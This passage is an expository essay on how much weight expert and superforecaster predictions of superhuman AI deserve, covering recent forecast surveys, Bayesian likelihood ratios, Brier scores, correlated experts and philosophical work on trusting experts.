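# Can expert forecasts count as evidence that superhuman AI is near?

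## What is being predicted, and why is there so little data?

Forecasts of superhuman AI are estimates of when, if ever, AI systems will outperform the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. They come from AI researchers, heads of AI companies, economists, and professional and amateur forecasters of world events. Some answer surveys, some post probabilities on public platforms and revise them as news comes in, and some build mathematical models that extend trends in computing power or test scores. Nobody has yet observed a superhuman AI system, so claims that one is near, meaning within about five years, depend heavily on these forecasts. Readers need to know what each forecaster is predicting before they can judge how much weight the forecast deserves.

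### The range of current forecasts

One of the later dates comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers the eighth wave of an ongoing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, people who were exceptionally accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-term world events. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, panelists answered a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI at or above human level across most cognitive work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave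 about an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

It is easy to misread the 2050 figure, which applies only to futures in which the panel does come to agree. Multiplying the two answers gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039, and puts the point of even odds somewhere in the later 2050s. (This is rough, because the product of two medians need not be the median of the products.)

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, predicts a much earlier date. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that what they call a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows the work down by much. They also put a 35–65% chance on AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group with the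 shortest timelines, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group changed its forecast mainly because of a report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, on the speed of progress at the AI company Anthropic. The same report led Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, to shorten his timelines. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) explains that AI was already accelerating AI research much more than he had expected.

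Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, said in an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that the chance of superintelligence within a year is about one in three if development does not slow. He described systems "much better than humans at almost everything". Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), he gave a 10–20% chance that within three years AI systems will improve AI research in a self-reinforcing loop strong enough to produce roughly ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo, in the same debate, gave it more than 50%. Although Erdil is a prominent sceptic about the next three years, his median for full automation is 2040, ten years earlier than the LEAP median.

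Forecasts from two other groups fall in between or later. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by type of forecaster, includes the public forecasting platform Metaculus. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, cite a 2023 survey of thousands of published AI researchers. The survey had separate questions on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the full automation of labour.

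| Forecaster and date | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that a commercially available AI system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | HLMI: machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Median 2047 |
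| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour: machines take over every occupation | Median 2116 |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | An AI system meets four conditions, among them general robotic ability | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Probably during 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown |
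| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI surpasses top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI systems are much better than humans at almost everything | About one in three within a year, if nothing slows |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

### How much of the gap comes from different targets

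Much of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the different definitions in the middle column. A Superhuman AI Researcher only has to master one occupation inside one company, and it doesn't have to be sold or recognised by a panel. AGI in LEAP's sense has to beat strong professionals in every desk job, at a limited price and on the open market, and a majority of the panelists then have to agree that it has done so. A company could therefore be running a Superhuman AI Researcher next year while LEAP's AGI was still a decade away, without either forecast being wrong.

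Of all these targets, TED-AI is the closest to superhuman AI as defined above, but it also differs from LEAP's question. It requires more skill (that of top experts, rather than LEAP's 90th percentile) but has no conditions on price or commercial release. Metaculus uses another definition, which 80,000 Hours considers both too strict, because robotics lags behind other abilities, and too lax, because a system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

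The gap is widest in the 2023 survey, where the researchers' median date for full automation came 69 years after their median for HLMI. Sarma and colleagues point out that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability, though the wording of the two questions may account for some of the difference. LEAP's experts also distinguish ability from effect. On a ten-level scale of AI's likely impact by 2040, they put an average probability of 35% on the top two levels, whose examples are agriculture and the rise of humans. Their answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance that it arrives by 2039. On the whole, they seem to think AI could transform society without meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

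Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists six different things that people date when they talk about "timelines":

- an AI system with some particular set of abilities
- an effect in the physical world
- the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome
- the point at which AI runs AI research and people are out of the loop
- a visible takeover by AI
- the death of everyone

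Someone who hears "2027" without hearing which of these it belongs to has learned very little.

The date of a forecast also matters. LEAP's panelists answered in the spring, six months before the METR report that led the AI Futures Project to change its forecast, so we can't tell from their answers what they would say now.

Definitions and dates do not explain all of the disagreement. Erdil and Kokotajlo were discussing the same event on the same day with the same public evidence, yet Kokotajlo's probability was more than two and a half times Erdil's. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

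Even when terms are defined carefully, people disagree about how soon a Superhuman AI Researcher would lead to AI that is superhuman at nearly everything. The AI Futures Project expects this step to follow quickly, because automated researchers would go on to build such AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that people with long timelines deny exactly this, because they think AI will still need data from fields outside AI research, which takes time to collect. METR studied the automation of AI research and gathered no evidence on what comes afterwards, so a reader can accept its findings and remain unpersuaded about superhuman AI. This reasoning seems right, but it doesn't establish how long the step would take, and Tadepalli says he has not thought about that enough to have a view.

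### Why there is so little to check the forecasts against

A weather forecaster gives a chance of rain each morning and knows by evening whether it rained. After a few years, anyone can compare a thousand of these forecasts with what happened. Forecasts of superhuman AI have no comparable record, because it has never arrived and can arrive for the first time only once. Sarma and colleagues write that the field "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration", where a resolved forecast is one whose outcome is known.

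If a forecast says superhuman AI will arrive by an early date and that date passes without it, the forecast counts as a miss. But until superhuman AI exists, every deadline that passes will resolve as "no", which favours anyone who predicted a later date, whether or not they had good reasons. Identifying a miss also takes some care. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. That was their single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. If 2027 was the peak of a wide spread of possible dates, the year passing without superhuman AI would be little evidence against that spread.

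Some forecasts may never resolve. The AI Futures Project's date for the Superhuman AI Researcher assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Christiano's one-in-three estimate has a similar condition. If companies or governments do slow AI development, perhaps because forecasts like these alarmed them, nobody will find out what would have happened otherwise. LEAP's question has a different weakness, which is that the panel's opinion decides how it resolves. The organisers had little choice, because no instrument can detect when AGI has arrived.

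Each existing measurement covers only part of the ability in question. The best known is METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR derives it mainly from software tasks, and the estimates become less precise as models improve because the test contains few very long tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

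Results on a test may also differ from results at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates on METR's scale with figures that OpenAI and Google released on their own internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's task lengths and 41 times as long as Google's. The kinds of task differed, so these ratios cannot show that METR measured its own tasks badly, but they do show that benchmark estimates can be much longer than estimates from workplace use.

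Even if the time horizon were known exactly, someone would still have to decide what length of task amounts to superhuman ability. The AI Futures Project has faced a smaller version of this problem with its Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to such a system, or whether any finite one would.

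Some forecasts address smaller questions about AI that can be checked sooner, such as how well models will score by the end of a given year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared such forecasts with 18 months of events and found that most predicted slower progress than occurred. These forecasts provide a track record, but on a different and easier task than predicting when superhuman AI will arrive.

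### Measurements, models and judgments

People arguing about timelines often treat three kinds of statement as one. METR's report on Anthropic and others' interpretations of it include all three.

A measurement records something that has already happened. For example, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, based on an internal version of an index that combines many test results into one score. This measurement could be wrong if the index misses important abilities or if the estimated rate depends on only a few data points.

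A model's output is a number that follows once somebody has chosen equations and assumptions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wanted to know how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to produce a doubling, if AI was the cause. (She had no part in the METR investigation.) Her reasoning runs like this. AI ability grows with computing power for training and with better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve at more than twice the old rate, and she takes two to three times. Finding better algorithms requires researchers' labour and computing power for experiments, and she assumes that they matter equally, so that

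rate of improvement ∝ √labour × √experiments.

If experiments are held fixed, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. She then raises the figure for doubling to about ten, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The arithmetic is sound, but the estimate depends on its assumptions. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic has very probably expanded its computing power for experiments faster than before. If so, a much smaller boost to researchers' labour would explain the same doubling.

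A judgment, or judgmental forecast, is a probability or date that a person reaches by weighing all the evidence they have, without a fixed rule. METR's estimate that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is a judgment. METR's investigators had evidence for it, but Anthropic redacted most of that evidence from the published report, so outside readers have to decide how far to trust the investigators.

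Lifland and colleagues report their model's results separately from their own all-things-considered forecasts. One version of the model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gives February 2027 as the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, while simpler extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. But the model also depends on judgment. In the spring, Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the change to how impressive he found Claude Opus 4.6. The model's date then moved closer partly because of his impression, which may well have been sound but which nobody measured.

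### What a probability means and how to score one

When Christiano says "one in three", he is stating a subjective probability, which is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. He cannot mean a frequency, because next year will happen only once. Someone who gives an event a probability of one third should think 33 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens.

Beliefs of this kind can be tested in groups. A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she gives 70% to each of ten unrelated events, for example, about seven should happen. But luck plays a large part in so small a sample. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see exactly seven happen only 27% of the time, and five or fewer 15% of the time. Ten forecasts can therefore reveal little beyond severe miscalibration.

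Calibration also doesn't show whether forecasts are useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a person who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The Brier score also rewards forecasts that distinguish rainy days from dry ones. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over all questions, so a lower score is better.

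| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |
| 0.6 | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

Confident forecasts score well when they are right and very badly when they are wrong. Because the errors are squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes 0.6 and says so can expect a score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If he exaggerates to 0.9, he can expect 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

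If AI surpassing top experts at virtually everything appears in December 2027, a forecaster who gave it 60% will score 0.16 and one who gave it 10% will score 0.81. The outcome will favour the first forecaster, but it cannot show whether either is well calibrated. Events that a calibrated forecaster rates at 10% happen one time in ten, and this could be one of them. No single outcome contradicts any probability except 0 and 1. The AI Futures Project's range of 35–65% for TED-AI is especially unlikely to look badly wrong, because every probability in it will score between 0.12 and 0.42 at the end of 2027, whether or not the system arrives.

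Splitting the event into more questions adds only limited evidence, because forecasts of the different parts will tend to be right or wrong together. A Superhuman AI Researcher, TED-AI and full automation all depend on many of the same facts about how AI develops. Ten such questions that resolve in the same year are therefore closer to one observation than to ten.

So someone who reads a forecast of superhuman AI can't check how well the forecaster has predicted events of this kind, and won't be able to until it is too late to be useful. The reader already had some opinion, perhaps a vague one, about how likely superhuman AI is in the next five years. Should the forecast change that opinion, and if so, by how much?

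## How can an expert's opinion be evidence at all?

An expert's forecast supports the claim that superhuman AI is near if experts are more likely to make such a forecast when the claim is true than when it is false. A positive blood test is evidence of a disease for the same reason. Statisticians measure this support with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

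Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that superhuman AI will arrive within five years. She asks an expert, who says "soon". She thinks this expert would say so with probability 0.6 if superhuman AI will arrive within five years and 0.3 if it won't. Imagine 1,000 such cases. Superhuman AI arrives within five years in 100 of them, and the expert says "soon" in 60 of those. It doesn't in the other 900, but the expert still says "soon" in 270 of them. The expert therefore says "soon" in 330 cases and is right in 60, so the reader's new probability should be 60/330, or about 18%.

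She can get the same answer faster by using odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, she multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 0.6/0.3 = 2. The new odds are 2 to 9, which is 18%.

But some experts would say "soon" almost regardless of whether it was true, perhaps because their company is raising money. If such an expert says "soon" with probability 0.6 when superhuman AI is near and 0.55 when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is only 1.09 and her belief rises to 10.8%. He may have the same credentials as the first expert and sound just as sure. He differs in how likely he would be to say "soon" if superhuman AI were far off, and she can't learn that by listening to him.

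A forecast of "not soon" would also change her belief, lowering it to 6% if it came from the first expert and to 9% if it came from the second. So if she treats an expert's forecast of early arrival as informative, she can't ignore the same expert when he predicts late arrival.

There are no past forecasts of superhuman AI to count, so the reader has to supply both the 0.6 and the 0.3 from her own judgment, which is the method's weak point.

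In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues that expert judgments are evidence only if experts are significantly more likely to be right than novices. As a general rule this seems a little too strict, because two novices who have seen different things can learn from each other. But the condition matters a lot to someone who has already heard plenty of amateur opinion about AI, because an expert who is no more reliable than the amateurs and gets his information from the same places would add almost nothing.

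### What a stated probability reveals

Forecasters usually give a probability instead of saying "soon", which makes their evidence harder to recover. A forecaster who puts the chance at one in three has odds of 1 to 2. If he started at 10% before he looked at the evidence, the evidence multiplied his odds by 4.5, but if he started at 25%, it multiplied them by only 1.5.

A reader who starts at 10% and trusts the expert's interpretation of the evidence should end up at 33% in the first case and 14% in the second, even though the expert announces the same number in both. Two forecasters who both say "one in three" may have seen evidence of very different strength, and readers usually can't tell because few forecasters publish their starting points.

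### What ten experts are worth

Experts' likelihood ratios can be multiplied together if their errors are independent, meaning that when one expert is wrong, the others are no more likely to be wrong. Suppose ten experts all say "soon", and each has a likelihood ratio of 2. The combined ratio is 1,024, so a reader who started at odds of 1 to 9 would move to 1,024 to 9, or about 99% sure.

AI forecasters' errors are very unlikely to be independent, because the forecasters study the same test results and read each other's posts. In November, Davidson and the AI Futures Project both moved their forecasts earlier because of the same METR report, so if that report is misleading, both will be wrong.

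Opinions can also spread without any evidence behind them. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal imagines a prominent thinker who guesses that some new danger has a 5% chance of killing everyone. A few colleagues remember the number and give similar ones when asked. Others then defer to what looks like agreement among experts. If the first guess had been 0.1%, that might have become the consensus instead. Someone who saw only the final numbers couldn't tell this process from a set of independent investigations.

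Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much information such a group provides. In the simplest version of their model, each expert estimates a quantity, such as a date, and the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). All the experts are equally accurate, and every pair of errors has the same correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Then n experts provide as much information as

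n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent experts. With ten experts and a correlation of 0.5, this is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. In the example, the likelihood ratio becomes 2 to the power of 1.8, or roughly 3.5, and the reader's belief rises from 10% to 28%.

Adding more experts hardly helps, because averaging cancels the errors particular to each expert but not the error they all share. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.5, no number of experts is worth more than two independent ones.

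| Correlation between errors | Independent experts that ten are worth | Belief after ten say "soon" | Most that any number can be worth | Highest belief they can justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99% | No limit | Approaches 100% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 81% | 10 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 57% | 5 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 28% | 2 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 19% | 1.1 | 19% |

(Applying the formula to yes-or-no answers is a simplification. It is exact if each expert reports a reading on a continuous scale and all the readings agree.)

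Even a correlation of 0.1 cuts the reader's belief from 99% to 81%. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, an earlier paper on the normal model, also found that the combined forecast is quite sensitive to dependence.

Unfortunately, nobody can measure the correlation for forecasts of superhuman AI until the errors are known, so the 0.5 is only an illustration.

 

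A survey of thousands of AI researchers gives a precise estimate of what they think, but as evidence about AI itself, it may be worth no more than the opinions of a handful of them. The title of a later note on Clemen and Winkler's result, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), is a good question to ask about any such survey. A reader should therefore consider how varied the experts are before considering how many there are. Two experts with unrelated errors are worth at least as much as a crowd of any size whose errors have a correlation of 0.5.

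### How a layperson can choose between experts

Experts on AI disagree, so a reader also has to decide whom to believe. Lahno, in *Challenging the Majority Rule*, compares this to the position of a patient who fears a serious disease, consults several specialists and gets inconsistent diagnoses. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two responses. The patient can try to settle the medical question herself or try to judge which specialist is most reliable. The first looks unpromising because the specialists have training that she lacks.

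The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes the second way and lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- whether other experts agree
- what qualified third parties think of them, including their credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

A layperson who can't follow an argument can still notice that one expert answers objections while the other repeats himself. This is some evidence that the first expert understands the subject better, but he may only be the better debater. Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence. Few people can check an astronomer's calculations, for example, but anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. Forecasters of superhuman AI have no such record yet.

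Goldman reasons about agreement in much the same way as Clemen and Winkler. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says. Once a layperson has heard from the guru, even a thousand followers give her no further evidence, because they would agree with him whether or not he was right. Their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that this principle has exceptions. If the followers compared several gurus before they chose this one, their choice is evidence that he is reliable, even though they now copy him on every question. Similarly, when a young AI researcher defers to a senior colleague about timelines, her opinion adds no new information about AI, but it may be evidence that the colleague is reliable.

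### When reasons replace authority

Experts often give reasons for their conclusions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, argues in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) that an expert's belief adds little evidence for someone who has examined those reasons directly. In his account, the truth affects what arguments are available, and the arguments affect what the expert believes. Someone who sees only the expert's belief can use it to guess how good the arguments are, but someone who has examined the arguments no longer needs to guess.

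It is a mistake to count both an expert's opinion and the evidence it is based on. Suppose a reader sees a published chart of AI progress and correctly judges that it has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises her probability that superhuman AI is near from 10% to 18%. An expert then tells her it is coming soon and explains that he believes this because of the same chart. If she doubles her odds again, she reaches 31%. But she has learned only that someone else has seen the chart, so she should stay at 18%.

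Yudkowsky thinks an expert's authority always carries some weight. A good expert is more likely to know of any evidence against his conclusion, and reading his arguments doesn't give the reader that knowledge. An expert's opinion is also informative when the reader can't tell whether the chart measures anything important.

Private knowledge is another exception. METR's estimate of how much AI has contributed to Anthropic's acceleration is more useful to an outsider than it would be if all the evidence were public, because the estimate is her only way to learn about the redacted evidence.

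Some knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can't fully put it into words. Someone who has trained large models for years may have a sense of which problems will soon be solved, much as an experienced nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse before any instrument shows it. Kokotajlo's impression of Claude Opus 4.6 may be knowledge of this sort. But people with only a hunch will also say that they can't fully explain their view, so we can tell them apart from people with tacit knowledge only by their track records.

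People who write medical guidelines have a stricter rule. Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman (2019), in *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines*, argue that expert opinion is not evidence. Evidence consists of facts that support a conclusion, and experts use their judgment to interpret it. A doctor who says that a drug works is giving an opinion, but if she reports that she gave it to twenty patients and fifteen recovered, her report is evidence, though weak. Guideline panels can ask their members for such reports and record them systematically, so that others can examine them.

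This seems to contradict the Bayesian account, which counts anything as evidence if it is more likely under one hypothesis than another. I think the conflict arises mostly because whether an opinion is evidence depends on who is asking.

Members of a medical guideline panel form their opinions by reading clinical studies. If the panel then treated those opinions as additional evidence, it would count the studies twice. An outsider who has seen none of the studies can still reasonably learn something from the panel's conclusions.

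The medical distinction is still useful for AI. When an employee of an AI company reports that a model completed a week's work unaided, outsiders can ask which work, who checked it and how often the model failed. The conclusion that superhuman AI is two years away is an interpretation of such reports, and a reader who has already counted the reports as evidence should give the interpretation much less additional weight.

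### Whether the probabilities have any basis

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that some AI forecasts deserve no weight in public decisions. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster who gives a probability that AI will cause human extinction has only three ways to justify it to a sceptic.

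One basis for a forecast is induction from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. For extinction by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that the quality of a reference class is a matter of degree. Coin tosses have excellent reference classes, car accidents have good ones, and wars and revolutions have doubtful ones.

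An expert's forecast can also be evidence if it is deduced from a trustworthy model. Nobody has ever seen a huge asteroid strike, but scientists can estimate the risk by extrapolating from the relation between size and frequency in thousands of small impacts. For AI, several researchers have estimated the computing power that AGI would need by assuming that it must perform about as many computations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such assumptions far weaker than those behind the asteroid estimate.

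That leaves subjective probability, where forecasters ask people to trust their judgment because of their track record. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a good record in one field may not carry over to another. If an excellent election forecaster announced that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe the prediction.

They also show that ordinary records are almost useless for judging forecasts of rare events. Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability, and another does the same except that she never goes below 1%. When the true probability is one in a million, her forecast is 10,000 times too high. Yet such events make up only a small part of her record, and each one barely worsens her Brier score. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts before the better forecaster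 had a 95% chance of a better score.

Much of that trillion is needed because the two forecast different events, so luck affects each separately. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck would cancel and about 80,000 forecasts would be enough. That is still more than anyone could make in a career, so the conclusion holds.

However, it doesn't carry over to most forecasts of superhuman AI, because they are not forecasts of rare events. If someone gives a 30% chance to things that happen only 10% of the time, then after 50 independent forecasts she would expect 15 of the events and see about 5, a gap too large to blame on luck. But nobody has 50 independent forecasts of anything like superhuman AI.

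Narayanan and Kapoor treat forecasts of AI milestones differently from forecasts of extinction. They call milestone forecasts "more achievable and meaningful", and they accept that someone who has predicted past milestones well is more likely to predict later ones well. Forecasts of superhuman AI fall somewhere between the two. Superhuman AI is a milestone, but it is very different from the test scores that forecasters have practised on, and people don't agree on how to recognise it.

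They also set a higher standard than the Bayesian one, because they ask what a forecaster must show before a government may restrict people's freedom on the basis of his forecast. A reader revising her own beliefs needs less, because an expert's statement can be correlated with the truth even if he can't justify it to a sceptic. But she still needs some idea of the likelihood ratio, and their criticism applies there. They suspect that forecasts of AI risk depend heavily on what people believed when they entered the field. If so, those people would have said much the same thing whatever the evidence, and the likelihood ratio is near the 1.09 of the expert who says "soon" regardless.

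Molly Hickman, then at Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that people who refuse to give numbers make forecasts anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, write of policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", and they predict that restricting AI development would increase the risk. People interpret a word like "negligible" very differently, whereas a number can be compared with other numbers and with later events.

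She illustrates this with two people who disagree about the chance of extinction by AI. The sceptic puts it at one in a million and the worrier at 10%. The sceptic also sees a 1% chance that AI will enable a cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, while the worrier sees an 80% chance. If the attack happened, the sceptic might raise their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand, while the worrier would barely move, to 10.2%.

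The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. If there is a 1% chance of an event that would raise the risk to one in a thousand, the risk today must be at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times what the sceptic said. This slip in the example rather helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have found the contradiction if the sceptic had said "negligible" now and "worrying" after an attack.

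Hickman also gives a real case of forecasting an event with no obvious reference class. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% on December 15, 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11. On February 9, Al Jazeera had published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on February 24.

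The forecast moved in the right direction as the evidence came in, as it should if such numbers contain information. But the first two probabilities would have earned Brier scores of 0.44 and 0.30, both worse than the 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. A single question can't prove much, and wars have far more precedents than superhuman AI does. The case is good evidence that people can sometimes put a useful probability on an event that looks unique, but poor evidence that forecasters would get superhuman AI right.

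Hickman is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor on accountability than the tone of their exchange suggests. She argues that if the speed of AI progress keeps surprising someone, people should trust that person less when he dismisses AI as hype. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the same principle for milestones.

### Where a low probability comes from

Even if all this means that forecasts of superhuman AI are worthless, it doesn't follow that superhuman AI is very unlikely to arrive soon.

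In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, Bouchard (2025) accused the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, of basing its views of AGI on gut intuition. In the discussion under the post on the movement's online forum, Bouchard put the probability of AGI within a decade at "much less than a 0.05% chance". David Mathers, a professional forecaster, asked whether that was also a subjective guess. Bouchard said that of course it was, that such guesses have very little value, and that the discussion had seemed to require a number.

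Mathers answered that if nobody can predict technology five years ahead, nobody should be very confident that AGI is far away. He added that someone who holds this view can still criticise people who are confident that it is near.

His point is clearer in odds. A 0.05% chance is odds of 1 to 1,999. To get there from 10%, a reader would need evidence that is 222 times as likely if AGI is far off as if it is near. Ignoring the experts means giving their statements a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the reader at 10%. As in the thought experiment about rare events, nobody has a record long enough to show that they can tell a 0.05% chance from a 1% chance.

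Ignorance doesn't justify a high number either. titotal describes a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and is asked how likely Yellowstone is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. He wants to be humble, so he says 5%, treating his own uncertainty as if it were a fact about the volcano. The best scientific estimate is about one in 14,000.

But geologists derive their low number from a record of past eruptions, and nobody has a similar record for AGI. Bouchard would have to derive the 0.05% from arguments about the technology, and offers some, chiefly that current methods leave basic research problems unsolved. Bouchard also cites a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That may be good evidence, but it is expert opinion about the future, so a reader who gives all such opinion a likelihood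 ratio of 1 can't use it. She keeps the probability she started with and has to defend it on other grounds.

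## How well have experts and forecasters predicted AI so far?

Over the past five years, AI improved faster on difficult tests than most forecasters expected. But several well-known people predicted changes to jobs and products that came late or still haven't come. Unlike forecasts of superhuman AI, these predictions can be scored, and readers can use the results to decide how much to adjust the next forecast they hear.

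### Early predictions and surveys of researchers

*How We're Predicting AI* (Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the oldest from 1950. More than a third of the forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years after the date of their prediction. The experts' predictions closely resembled those of non-experts, as well as predictions that had already failed. Many of the predicted dates were still in the future, so Armstrong and Sotala couldn't tell which group was more accurate. But if the experts had known something the non-experts didn't, their predictions would probably have looked different.

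Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks about HLMI and about narrower milestones, some of which might arrive soon enough to check the forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, gives reasons for both doubt and hope about such forecasts. Political experts in one long study predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation, and scientific breakthroughs seem even harder to foresee than politics. But progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been surprisingly regular over long periods, and the average of many people's predictions is usually much better than a randomly chosen person's.

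According to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the survey had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that the expected dates for 21 of 32 milestones moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two surveys. A year's news can reasonably change a forecast, but a shift of 13 years suggests that many researchers had not been watching the trend that led to ChatGPT, or had not believed it would continue.

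### The tournament of 2022

The most thorough test of AI forecasts ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 superforecasters and domain experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put them in online groups, with superforecasters and experts kept separate. Later they merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone argued again and submitted new forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on this. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the incentives rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's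 forecasts more accurate. Few other forecasts of AI have involved this much effort.

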